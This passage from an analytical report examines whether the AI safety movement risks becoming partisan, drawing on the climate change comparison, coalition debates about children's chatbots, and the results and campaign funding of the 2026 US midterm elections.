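The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became partisan in the United States although everybody needs a habitable planet. It gives three reasons: industries with money at stake worked to label the issue as left-wing, the proposed remedies resembled what the left already wanted, and activists took positions on many unrelated subjects. Activists could have avoided only the last by staying on topic. AI companies also have money at stake, so a safety movement that stayed on topic could still become partisan.

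Some readers objected to the essay's distinction. One wrote that many people in AI safety think their causes share a single root, such as society's failure to coordinate. Another thought the movement's dislike of the left had been a serious mistake, because people with a left-wing distrust of business would have been less willing to join AI companies. The essayist replied by naming Republicans who worried about AI, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, and pointing out that their party held power.

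The Transformer article and the essay conflict less than their titles suggest. The essay's examples of hobby politics have nothing to do with AI, while the article calls for allies on subjects that all involve AI. Children's chatbots are an intermediate case. No law on chatbots will stop an AI system from escaping human control, so by a strict definition the cause does not require work on chatbots for children. But if a bill on dangerous models can pass only with the votes of politicians who care about children, an alliance with them is necessary.

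Soares's career shows how far the movement had shifted. In 2022 he criticised alignment researchers for working on easier problems. In February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and in March he spoke at the San Francisco protest. He was now trying to persuade a broader group of people, though he had not broadened his definition of the danger.

### The midterm elections of 2026

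AI was a newly prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026. The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a campaign group that favours safety rules.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's groups badly, but AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become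 much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

These two accounts weakly support the case for a coalition. WilmerHale listed everyday subjects, like those Transformer's earlier article had recommended, and Transformer reported that pro-safety groups did well in the same elections. But if the issue of AI decided few votes, those groups may owe much of their success to the national swing. Suppose a group supported 20 candidates and 16 won. If the national swing would have elected 15 of them anyway, the group's support won at most one seat.

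The essay's advice was to avoid unrelated subjects such as immigration. Jobs, bills and chatbots are all AI issues, so neither account tests that advice. Campaign groups could run a better test by randomising leaflets or advertisements so that similar candidates put different messages about AI to similar voters.

WilmerHale's account is more relevant to the fear that Semafor reported in 2024. If candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs and children's chatbots, at least some of AI safety's broader subjects appeal to both, as Nelson expected. In 2025, the British and American governments singled out bias, free speech and "censorship" as subjects to reject. The political danger therefore seems to come more from those particular subjects than from the number of subjects that "safety" covers.

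Leicht's objection will remain unresolved until the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, passes a law. Members could protect children from chatbots, make data centres pay for their own electricity and tell voters they had dealt with AI safety, without requiring any tests for loss of control.
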